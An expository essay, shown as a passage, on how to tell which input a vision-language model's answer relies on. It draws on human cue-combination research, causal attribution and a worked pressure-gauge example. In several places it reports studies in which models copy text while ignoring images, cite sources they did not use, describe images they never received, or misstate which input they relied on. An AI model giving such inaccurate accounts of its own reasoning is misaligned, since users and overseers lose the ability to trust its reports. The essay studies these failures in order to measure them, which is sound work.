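# Specifying which evidence an AI system should rely on: lessons from human cue combination

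## The problem of right answers from the wrong evidence

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The image and the text often contain some of the same information, as when a scan comes with a doctor's note or a product photograph with a description. Anyone who relies on the answer has reason to care which input it came from as well as whether it is right. Researchers call the relation between an answer and the input behind it grounding. Psychologists have studied a closely related problem in people since the 1960s, measuring how much a person relies on sight, touch or hearing when more than one of them carries information about the same thing.

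Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of a pressure gauge in a plant, along with the operator's log entry, and asks it for the pressure. The needle is at 6.2 bar, the operator typed 6.2, and the model answers 6.2. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model read the dial or ignored the photograph and copied the log. The two methods give different answers only when the log is wrong, for example because the operator typed 2.6 by mistake or entered yesterday's figure. A model that reads the dial then still answers 6.2, while a model that copies the log repeats an error that the photograph could have corrected.

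Boston Dynamics's robot Spot already photographs instruments in industrial facilities, and *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that can read the pictures. The model succeeded on 93% of the company's instrument-reading tests when it could zoom in and run code on the image, and on 86% when it could not. The previous version succeeded on 23%. Moving needles were harder. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on videos of circular, linear and Vernier gauges, and found that they had only a limited ability to follow the needle and interpret the scale. Both results date from April 2026, and newer models may well do better. The photograph and the log are both good evidence, but either can sometimes mislead.

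### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose the operators get the log right 98 times in 100 (an invented figure). A model that copies the log then scores 98%, while a model that uses only the dial scores the 93% given above. The copying model scores higher even though it is wrong every time the log is wrong. If every log entry in the test set happens to be correct, it scores 100%.

Accuracy counts matches between answers and an answer key, so two models that give the same answers on the test items get the same score, even if they would behave differently on other items. To tell them apart, a tester needs items on which the photograph and the log point to different answers. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) built such items for four open models, using 2,000 questions about photographs. With a caption that contained the right answer, all four models scored between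 92.5% and 94.2%. When the caption instead named a similar but wrong animal, colour or position, the models abandoned between 34.8% and 71.4% of their correct answers in favour of the caption's claim. Models with nearly equal accuracy therefore differed by up to a factor of two in how often a wrong caption changed a correct answer. The largest of these models has about eight billion parameters, so the percentages are no guide to the strongest systems.

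Models that ignore the images often still do well on benchmarks designed to test vision. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and put the questions to four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without telling them the images were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions it had not been trained on, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

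*MMGist* (2026) traces such results to two sources. The wording of a question or its answer options may leave only one plausible choice, or the question may ask for general knowledge that a language model already has. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

Reading the model's explanation does not solve this problem. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, models described features of images they had never received, and these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of images they had received.

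A model that scores well on these blind tests may still have used the images when it had them. Benchmark designers can largely resolve this uncertainty by writing questions whose text reveals almost nothing about the answer. On the 522 visual reasoning tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them, and only four tasks yielded a correct blind answer on all three attempts. A good score on that benchmark is therefore decent evidence that the model used the images. The same fix would not work for the gauge, because the log entry is supposed to be informative and removing it would change the task.

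Timing is a more direct way to detect this problem. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested models under conditions in which parts of an image arrived late, and 39.3% of the correct answers came before the evidence that the question required, so they cannot have relied on it. The paper also scored how well models identified the evidence for their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-VL-4B differed modestly in accuracy, at 73.6% and 69.3%, but their evidence scores were 0.654 and 0.346. I put less weight on this comparison, because a model could use the right region of an image and still report it badly.

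Another way to test whether a model relies on the picture is to blur it step by step. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this until no outline was recognisable and recorded which answers never changed. On RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph, about half the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of those were correct. An unchanged answer can be legitimate while enough of the picture remains, but at the strongest blur it is hard to argue that the answer came from the picture.

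### Cues, noise, reliability and priors

The vocabulary for describing such cases comes from perception research. A cue is a signal that carries information about some property of the world; the photograph and the log entry are both cues to the pressure. In *Merging the senses into a robust percept* (2004), Ernst and Bülthoff acknowledged that the field had no precise definition of a cue, and used the term for any sensory information that gives rise to an estimate. A modality is a channel through which cues arrive, such as vision, hearing or touch for people, and image, text or audio for models. One modality can carry several cues, as when a photograph shows both a needle and a digital display.

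Every cue is noisy. Ernst and Bülthoff point out that if a person estimates the same length ten times, the ten answers will differ slightly. A cue's reliability is the inverse of the variance of the estimates it gives. If readings of the dial scatter around the true pressure with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, their variance is 0.01 and the reliability is 100. In poor light the standard deviation might double to 0.2 bar, which raises the variance to 0.04 and cuts the reliability to 25. Reliability measures only scatter, so a cue can be very reliable and still be wrong, as when a camera mounted at a bad angle makes every reading 0.3 bar too high.

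Landy, Banks and Knill, in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, give two reasons why cues are imperfect. The link between the cue and the property varies from scene to scene, and the observer measures the cue with some error. Both apply to the plant, where the pressure may have changed since the operator looked at the dial, and glare on the glass may hide part of the scale.

A prior is what an observer or a model expects before it takes the present evidence into account. If the line has run near 6 bar for months, a smudged dial that could show either 6 or 9 probably shows 6. Ghosh and Butler (2026) explain in their review, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, that such priors pull estimates towards common values. This usually helps. But a prior also gives a model a third way to answer correctly without reading the gauge, besides the log and the wording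 of the question. It fails when the reading is abnormal, which is what the gauge is there to detect.

### From capture to weighting

Research on human perception may offer answers because people face the same arrangement of evidence. Someone who holds a cup while looking at it has two imperfect cues to its size and forms one impression. An experimenter can make the cues disagree and see which one the impression follows. In 1964 the psychologists Rock and Victor did this with a plastic square 25 mm wide. *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* (Hershberger and Misceo, 1996) describes the set-up. People grasped the square through a silk cloth, which hid the hand, and looked at it for five seconds through a lens that made it appear 15.8 mm wide. They noticed nothing odd. Asked afterwards to pick out a matching square by touch alone, they chose squares that averaged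 16.2 mm, about 96% of the way from the felt size to the seen size. Researchers came to call this visual capture. In 1967 Scientific American's *Vision and Touch* reported to general readers that vision completely dominates touch and even shapes it, contrary to the older view that touch teaches people how to see.

The strong claim did not last. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* (Umemura, 2014) reports that when Heller used stained glass to blur people's view of an object in 1983, the contribution of sight fell to roughly that of touch. Sound can also override sight. People who see one flash and hear two beeps often report two flashes. Welch and Warren proposed that the more precise or more appropriate modality prevails, which would mean that vision usually dominates for space and hearing for time. Ernst and Bülthoff objected that dominance depends on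 how reliable an estimate a person can get from a particular stimulus, not on the modality itself, since one sense can be precise in one direction and poor in another. Vision, for example, locates the hand better from side to side than in depth.

Rock and Victor's result depended on the procedure. Their participants might have disregarded touch and matched the size they remembered seeing. Hershberger and Misceo repeated the experiment with 72 students, a lens that halved the visible size, and several trials each, so that people had reason to attend to what they felt. Vision dominated when the students chose a match by eye, and touch dominated when they chose by hand, whether or not they knew in advance which they would use. Since the dominant cue changed with the way the question was asked, a single prompt may be a poor basis for inferring a model's habits.

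By then, researchers were moving from asking which sense wins to asking how much each contributes. Ernst and Banks (2002) supplied a rule that uses the reliability of each cue to predict how strongly one dominates. Later models added a judgement about whether two cues have the same source, since combining them makes sense only if they do. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) see the same shift in work on AI models, from early reports of a "blind faith in text" towards an account of when text or image prevails.

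A machine need not weigh cues the way people do, so the methods of cue-combination research are more useful here than its findings about people. Landy and colleagues argue that to test whether a person uses the evidence as well as possible, a researcher must first define the task, the stimulus and the relation between the stimulus and the property in question, all in quantitative terms. A plant operator who wants to specify what a gauge-reading model should rely on needs to define much the same things.

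### Three questions about the gauge

The system should use the photograph, the gauge's log entry and the line's usual pressure, because all three are relevant to the answer. It should ignore a log entry for a different gauge, however clearly the operator wrote it.

A fixed ranking of sources cannot determine how much each should count. Basavaraj and Chandel observe that a model should rely on a clear document over an image it can barely see, but should not discount a clear image just because a document asserts the opposite. A rule that the photograph always overrides the log would therefore fail when the lens fogs up.

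Perception researchers have a method for checking which evidence an answer relies on, and others have begun to apply it to AI. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine language models estimation tasks modelled on classic perception experiments and concluded that "accuracy does not guarantee robustness". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses the cue-conflict method itself, in which the experimenter supplies two slightly different cues to the same quantity and works out from the answer how much each one counted. For the gauge, this could mean a photograph with the needle at 6.0 bar and a log entry of 6.4. An answer of 6.4 then suggests that the model copied the log, and an answer of 6.0 that it read the dial. If the answers to many such pairs tend to fall a quarter of the way from the dial to the log,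 at 6.1 in this case, the log has a weight of one quarter in the estimate.

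## What it means for an output to depend on an input

People who call an answer grounded may mean any of four things. An input supports an answer if its content gives a reader good reason to accept the answer. A model cites an input if it names that input as its source. An answer depends on an input if changing the input would change the answer. An input has weight if a measurable share of a combined estimate comes from it, like the log entry that moved the answer a quarter of the way from the dial reading to the logged value. When a model reads the dial in the photograph and cites the photograph, all four usually hold for the photograph. But support, citation and dependence can each hold without the other three, and weight can hold without support or citation.

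### Support, citation, dependence and weight

An input can support an answer even if the model neither cites it nor depends on it. Suppose a photograph shows a gauge needle at 6.2 bar, but the model copies the same figure from a log and cites the log as its source. The photograph supports the answer, but the model would have answered 6.2 whatever the photograph showed.

Now suppose the lens has fogged over and no needle is visible. The model copies its answer from the log and adds "according to the photograph". This is citation alone, because the photograph supports no reading and had no effect on the answer.

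Dependence can occur alone, as when a log sheet gives the operator's name but no pressure. The dial has two scales, and through some quirk of training the model might read the bar scale for one name and the psi scale for another, so that changing the name changes its answer from 6.2 to 90. The name supports neither answer, and the model does not cite it. The name also has no weight, because it is not an estimate of the pressure.

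Weight is harder to isolate because a small weight may not change the rounded answer. Suppose the entry for a neighbouring gauge has a weight of 0.05 in the model's estimate, and the model rounds to one decimal. With the needle at 6.2 and the neighbour's entry at 6.0, the estimate is 6.19 and the answer is 6.2. If the entry were 5.8, the estimate would be 6.18 and the answer would still be 6.2. The influence of such a small change would show only over many photographs, where some estimates fall close enough to a rounding point for the answer to change. An entry of 4.0 would change even this answer, to 6.1. So a weight above zero always means that some change to the input would change the answer, though perhaps not the change a tester tried.

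### What support labels and citations leave out

Most groundedness checks on language models test whether a source supports the output, and they usually give a yes or a no. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue that this is too coarse. They gave four commercial systems a report on a fictional company with total revenue of $847.2 million and asked for the company's revenue. A yes-or-no check would pass all four answers, even though one repeated the figure, one quoted it with some context, one rounded it, and one paraphrased, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing.

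They propose to label each pair of a statement S and a source document D with a support relation R(S, D). Labels could include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that holds only under extra assumptions. For the gauge, "6.2 bar" is a quotation from the log, while "the pressure is normal" also depends on an assumption about the normal range. Readers could use the labels to see which statements need checking. They do not yet have a settled list of labels or a benchmark, and they worry that assumption-based categories could multiply without limit.

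A longer list would not show how the model arrived at its answer, because R takes only the statement and the document as inputs. A model that reads the dial and one that copies the log produce the same statement from the same material, so any taxonomy of this kind gives them the same label.

A citation names a source but doesn't show that the output depended on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that has learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then attach a document that agrees, which looks exactly like a faithful citation. The paper estimates that up to 57% of the citations in its experiments were unfaithful in this way.

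In a more tightly controlled version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9.1% and 14.8% of citations moved to the edited passage, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The base model had only seven billion parameters, and three versions of it trained to search for correct answers did no better. The experiment shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not where the answer came from, since the Ledger article was available both times.

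Asking the model which input it relied on is not much safer. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a film's poster and plot summary and asked for its genres. The models also stated which answer each input alone would have supported, and the researchers then ran the models on each input alone. The models reported that the text alone, but not the poster alone, would have given the same answer as both together in 48.8% of cases, but this was true in only 25.5%. They reported that neither input alone would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, but the actual figure was 38.0%.

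For 55 driving questions, annotators had marked the camera views that contained the answer. Most of the models' self-reports matched the marked views more reliably than the single-input runs did. But a model can name the right evidence without having used it.

### Dependence as a difference between two distributions

Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a definition of dependence has to compare probabilities. Write P(y | v, t) for the probability that the model answers y when it receives photograph v and log entry t, with the question and all settings fixed. The output depends on the log, given this photograph, if there is some other entry t′ for which

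P(· | v, t) ≠ P(· | v, t′).

The dot stands for the whole distribution over answers. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose that when the log entry is 6.2, the model answers 6.2 in 90% of runs and 6.1 in 10%. When the entry is 2.6, it answers 6.2 in 70%, 6.1 in 10% and 2.6 in 20%. The difference is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, because a fifth of the probability moves from 6.2 to 2.6.

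A weight summarises the same comparison in one number, the change in the average answer divided by the change in the log, but models with the same weight can behave differently. With the needle at 6.0 and the log at 6.4, one model might always answer 6.1, while another answers 6.0 three times in four and 6.4 otherwise. Both give the log a weight of one quarter. If the operator mistakenly enters 2.6 in the log when the needle is at 6.2, the first model, which blends the two readings, is wrong every time, with an answer of 5.3. The second, which switches between them, is right three times in four, so an operator would want to know which kind of model is in use.

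The tester has to set the log entry rather than wait for it to vary on its own. In the plant's own records, the photograph and the log change together because the pressure determines both, so a model's answers would correlate with the log even if the model used only the photograph.

Testers also need to know how often the outcome occurs without the edit. In one variant of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 79–90% of the edited runs and in 100% of the runs without planted words, so the high rate in the edited runs doesn't show that the planted words caused the citation.

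The definition must also specify which change to make to the input. Removing a whole photograph of a gauge tests for a much weaker dependence than moving the gauge's needle. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a given object was in a picture. Without any image, accuracy fell to near chance, so the answers did depend on the image. But when they blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still said yes in 90% of cases, compared with 96% before. When they replaced the object with a different one, the six models they tested still said yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to produce those answers. The equivalent for a gauge would be a model that recognises the pump room and reports its usual pressure.

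The same kind of replacement works for text. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a language model that learned to use retrieved documents during its initial training. When the researchers edited the documents to support a different answer, this model was better than its comparison models at giving that answer. It did worse when it had no documents, which is a real drawback if the documents are sometimes missing.

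If a model should give no answer when evidence is missing, a tester can remove the evidence and count refusals. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* describes a contract that gives a buyer ten working days to report a defect. Without that clause, a model should say that the file doesn't settle whether a notice after fifteen days was in time. Even a correct answer counts as a failure, because it must have come from memory or a guess. The method combines the error rates for answering without the evidence and for failing to answer with it, then converts the result into bits. Whether an answer is right or wrong carries at most one bit. A combined error rate of 5% leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.71 bits must have come from the document. This minimum applies to the whole document, so it doesn't give the weight of any one sentence.

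### Invariance and shortcuts

If the answer must not depend on an input u, such as the log of a neighbouring gauge, it should be invariant to u, meaning that P(· | v, t, u) should equal P(· | v, t, u′) for every pair of values u and u′. No finite test can establish exact equality. Khan and Bhuyan, for instance, could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more between their models, so their finding of no improvement does not rule out a smaller improvement.

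Training for accuracy alone does not produce invariance. Parcalabescu gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It scores well but labels a cow on a beach as a camel. Because cows and grass always appear together, nothing in the data favours learning the cow over the grass, and more photographs of the same kind would not help. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

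Researchers first described shortcuts in image classifiers, but newer models use them too. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models given noise instead of pictures still averaged about 95% on ordinary questions, but did much worse on questions about surprising scenes. Copying the log is the same kind of shortcut if 98 of 100 entries are right.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the requirement. Let Z be information that should not affect the output, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, so changing Z never changes the output. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change whether the predictor classifies it as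 favourable.

Changing Z to z′ goes further than editing one field, because X(z′) includes everything that Z influences. If Z is the operator on duty, a different operator means a different name on the sheet, different handwriting and perhaps a different camera angle. The condition also applies to each case separately. If a model answers 6.1 and 6.3 for two photographs, and 6.3 and 6.1 when the shift changes, the overall distribution of its answers is the same but the model is not invariant.

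Ordinary records allow a partial check of invariance. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the true value causes the input, as pressure causes the needle's position, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same true value. If the night shift runs the line at a higher pressure, the model's answers should differ between shifts overall, but they should not vary by shift among readings whose true pressure was 6.2. A model can pass this check without being invariant, because no record contains the photograph that a different operator would have taken. A tester who can edit the inputs can run a better check.

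### When two inputs agree

Removal tests are unreliable when inputs are redundant. Suppose the needle in the photograph and the log both show 6.2. The model still answers 6.2 from the log if the photograph is removed, and from the photograph if the log is removed. A tester who removes one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the model would have no evidence for the reading if both were removed.

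Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the usual legal test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) applies this test to a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either alone would have burned the forest down. Without the lightning, the match would still have burned the forest down, and vice versa, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

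Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. It applies the but-for test while imagining, within limits, that other events had been different. If the arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other events as they actually were, but not imagine them different. Under this version, the lightning and the match together form one cause, and each is only part of it. Likewise, in the gauge example, the photograph and the log together are the cause of the answer.

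In a related case, preemption, a backup cause never comes into play. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's would have broken it without hers. Halpern gets this result by adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock doesn't hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. A model that consults the log only when it can't read the dial has the same structure, with the photograph in the role of Suzy's throw and the log in the role of Billy's. To apply Halpern's solution directly, a tester would need to know whether the model consulted the log, which the answer alone doesn't show.

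The table shows what three invented models would answer, in bar.

| Inputs | Uses the dial, or the log if there is no photograph | Uses the log, or the dial if there is no log | Averages the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle at 6.2, log 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Needle at 6.2, no log | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| No photograph, log 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Neither | no reading | no reading | no reading |
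| Needle at 6.2, log 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

Removing any combination of inputs cannot distinguish these models. Their outputs differ only in the last row, where the inputs disagree, which is why perception researchers use cue conflict.

Several standard methods for crediting inputs run into this limit. Leave-one-out attribution, a common one, scores each input by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes an extension that credits the model's own knowledge when no single removal lowers the log-probability. For the agreeing gauge, this extension could therefore attribute the pressure answer to the model's own knowledge rather than to its inputs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates leave-one-out scores with guaranteed accuracy, but an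 accurate score of zero is just as misleading here.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each input by the information it provides about the output beyond what the other inputs provide. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, and regard this as a strength because repeating a statement should not make it look more important. In their example, A gives a pedestrian directions, B repeats them, and the explanation should credit A. But if B repeats A exactly, A also scores zero.

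*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares leave-one-out with the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Under the Shapley value, the photograph and the log no longer both score zero. Whichever comes first makes the correct reading possible and the other adds nothing, so each scores one half. This divides the credit fairly, but all three models in the table get the same scores, so the Shapley value can't show which input a model would follow if the two disagreed.

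This kind of redundancy also occurs in practice. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) examined 51 questions for which a small model had received two supporting passages. For seven of them (13.7%), removing either passage alone changed nothing, but removing both produced a wrong answer. Javadov and colleagues gave models maths problems in two equivalent forms, text and a picture. Either form alone reproduced the answer to the combined input in 80.9% of cases on one task and 54.6% on another.

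Removing inputs together shows that at least one of them matters, but the number of combinations grows quickly and exceeds a million for twenty passages. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem for the internal components of neural networks and recommends adding components as well as removing them. For inputs, this means checking what each can do alone. But when two inputs each suffice alone, this check doesn't reveal which one the model used, as the table shows.

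### Inputs that act through other inputs

The operator usually fills in the log after looking at the dial. If the model copies the log, a different needle position would have led to a different log entry and so to a different answer. But if a tester edits only the photograph, the answer stays the same. This edit measures the direct effect of the photograph, with the log held fixed. The total effect also includes any effect through the log, so to measure it, the tester also has to change the log to match the edited photograph.

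A model can create such a path by itself when it describes the image and then reasons from that description. In an experiment in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), the researchers replace the model's stored representation of the image partway through an answer but keep the text already written, so any change in the rest of the answer comes directly from the image. A specification for the gauge should therefore state whether the model may rely on its own description of the photograph or must take the reading from the photograph itself.

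Tracing such paths link by link can mislead, because dependence does not always carry over from one link to the next. Mueller repeats a well-known example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same can happen with fog on the lens. The fog makes the system use the log, which gives the correct 6.2. The system would also have answered 6.2 with a clear lens, so the answer does not depend on the fog.

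Some inputs affect the output only by changing how much another input counts. A note that the log entry is nine hours old contains no information about the pressure, but it may determine whether the model follows the log or the dial when the two disagree. The note makes no difference to the answer when they agree, so a tester who varies it only on agreeing pairs will miss its effect. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests this kind of influence in three Qwen models by swapping the stated reliability of sources. Sorting the same facts by source had less effect than adding a general rule for weighing them. How much source quality affects a model's answer can therefore depend on its instructions, and a result obtained under one prompt may not hold under another.

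### Changes in wording or confidence

Changing an input may alter a model's wording or confidence without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues measured confidence as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If the probability of "yes" falls from 98% to 70%, this margin drops from 3.9 to 0.8, but the answer is still yes. They found that the margin dropped when they hid the object in question, including in cases where the answer didn't change. By the definition above, the output in those cases depends on the object, but a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed this.

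Jain and Vedam gave a model a second copy of a passage it already had. The model gave the same correct answer to a question about two musical acts, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. A duplicate contains no new evidence, so it should not change the model's confidence, even if most users read only the answer.

Wording causes the opposite problem, because it can change when the meaning hasn't. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) measures reliance on a document by how much less likely the exact output becomes without it. By that measure, a log entry has an effect even if it only leads the model to write "6.2 bar" instead of "the gauge shows 6.2". *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a way to filter out such cases. The researchers removed one step from a model's written reasoning, had the model rewrite a later step, and rated how similar in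 meaning the new version was to the original. They counted ratings of 2 or lower as a real change and 8 or higher as no change, and discarded the cases in between.

Measuring confidence can also help show that an output depends on redundant inputs. In one variant of the forest fire example, Halpern adds variables that can represent the fire's intensity, since lightning and a match together might start a fiercer fire. The lightning and the match then each count as a cause on their own. Similarly, if a model is more confident when the photograph and the log agree than when it has only one of them, removing either will lower its confidence even though the answer remains 6.2.

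## Weighting cues by their reliability

A tester may find that the log has a weight of one quarter in a model's estimate, but can't judge whether that is too much or too little without knowing what the weight should be. Perception researchers get the target weights from an ideal observer, a theoretical observer that makes the best possible use of the cues under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, the ideal observer weights each cue by its reliability. Landy and colleagues trace the formula for these weights to a 1937 paper by the statistician W. G. Cochran on analysing a series of similar experiments.

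### Deriving the rule

Suppose the dial in the photograph reads x and the log entry is y. Each equals the true pressure plus a random error. The errors average zero and are independent of each other, and their variances are a for the photograph and b for the log. A weighted average of the two readings is

ŝ = w·x + (1 − w)·y,

where w is the weight of the photograph. Because the two weights add up to 1, this estimate is correct on average for any choice of w. The choice affects only how widely the estimates scatter. Multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the estimate is

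V(w) = w²a + (1 − w)²b.

With w close to 1, nearly all of the photograph's error gets into the estimate, and with w close to 0, nearly all of the log's. The lowest variance lies in between, where the derivative 2wa − 2(1 − w)b is zero. Solving for w gives

w = b / (a + b) = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/b).

In the second form, the inverse-variance rule, each cue's weight is its reliability divided by the total reliability of all the cues. Substituting this weight into V(w) gives a combined variance of ab/(a + b), or a combined reliability of 1/a + 1/b. Reliabilities therefore add, so another cue, however noisy, never makes the best estimate worse. Landy and colleagues state the same result for any number of cues.

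Suppose that gauge readings taken from the photograph have a standard deviation of 0.2 bar and log entries have a standard deviation of 0.4 bar. In tenths of a bar, the variances are 4 and 16. The photograph's weight is 16/20 = 0.8, the log's is 4/20 = 0.2, and the combined variance is 64/20 = 3.2. If the photograph shows 6.0 bar and the log entry is 6.4 bar, the best estimate is 6.08 bar. Its standard deviation is 0.18 bar, slightly lower than the 0.20 bar for the photograph alone.

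A plain average of the two readings would have a variance of 5, which is worse than ignoring the log. This happens whenever the noisier cue has more than three times the variance of the better one. But small errors in the weights add little variance. In this example V(w) equals 3.2 + 20(w − 0.8)², so a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 raises the variance only from 3.2 to 3.4. A specification for the gauge could therefore allow a fairly wide range of weights without losing much precision.

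Bayes' rule gives the same weights. For each possible pressure, one multiplies the probability of getting the dial reading by the probability of getting the log entry. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the product is highest at the weighted average above. A Gaussian prior works like another cue. If the line's pressure usually varies around 6 bar with a standard deviation of 0.4 bar, the prior is as reliable as the log, and the weights become two thirds for the photograph and one sixth each for the log and the prior.

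### What the rule assumes

Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, complains that experimenters rarely mention the rule's assumptions and often just assume they hold. The table lists each assumption with ways the gauge could violate it.

| Assumption | What it requires | A violation at the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Common source | Both cues concern the same quantity | The log entry belongs to another gauge |
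| Common units | The readings are on one scale before averaging | The log is in psi, the dial in bar |
| No bias | Each cue is right on average | A bad camera angle makes every reading too high |
| Independence | The errors are unrelated | The same glare misleads the camera and the operator |
| Gaussian noise | The errors follow a bell curve | The operator types 2.6 for 6.2 |
| Linear scale | Equal steps in pressure count equally across the range | The marks crowd together at the top of the dial |
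| Flat prior | No pressure is likelier than another in advance | The line nearly always runs near 6 bar |
| Known reliabilities | The observer can tell how noisy each cue is | The model doesn't notice that the lens has fogged up |

Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. Converting psi to bar is trivial, but the equivalent conversion in vision is not. Landy and colleagues note that depth from the difference between the two eyes' views and depth from relative motion depend on viewing distance in different ways, so the brain has to estimate that distance before it can average them. A known prior is easy to handle because it can be included in the average.

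The derivation above didn't assume Gaussian errors, so inverse-variance weights give the best weighted average whatever the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are Gaussian, no other unbiased estimate does better either. But with typing errors, a method other than a fixed weighted average can do much better. If the needle is at 6.2 and the operator types 2.6, the rule gives 5.48. A sensible reader would discard the log entry, because a gap that large suggests the two numbers don't describe the same thing.

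Bias is the most serious problem. If a badly angled camera makes every dial reading 0.5 bar too high, the scatter doesn't change, so the photograph keeps its weight of 0.8 and the combined estimate is 0.4 bar too high on average. With errors measured in tenths of a bar, its mean squared error is 3.2 + 4² = 19.2, compared with 16 for the log alone, so adding the photograph makes the estimate less accurate even though it reduces the variance. Scarfe points out that the more reliable cue is not necessarily the less biased one.

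### Seeing and feeling a ridge

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow the rule when they judge the height of something they can both see and feel. The object was a simulated horizontal ridge, 55 mm high on average, that stood out 30 mm from a flat background. Four people looked at it in a mirror, through glasses that gave the image depth. Under the mirror, two motorised devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger as if the hand were gripping a real ridge. Because a computer generated both the image and the forces, the researchers could set the seen and felt heights separately.

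They could also make vision less reliable by adding noise to the image, which consisted of random dots. The noise moved each dot forwards or backwards by a random amount, with a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 30 mm step between ridge and background. Touch stayed the same throughout.

The experiment began with each sense alone. Participants saw or felt two ridges in turn, for one second each, and chose the taller. One was always 55 mm high and the other varied. Plotting how often people called the varying ridge taller against its height gives an S-shaped curve. The curve crosses 50% at the point of subjective equality, the height at which the two ridges seem equally tall. A steeper curve means more precise judgements. Ernst and Banks defined the threshold as the extra height at which people answered "taller" 84% of the time. For touch, this was about 0.085 of the 55 mm height, or 4.7 mm.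 For vision, it rose from 0.04 (2.2 mm) without noise to 0.2 (11 mm) with the most noise.

These thresholds are enough to predict the weights. A threshold is √2 times the standard deviation of a single estimate, since each comparison involves errors about two ridges. The √2 cancels, so squared thresholds can stand in for variances:

visual weight = (touch threshold)² / [(visual threshold)² + (touch threshold)²].

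Without noise this gives 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or about 0.82. With the most noise it gives about 0.15.

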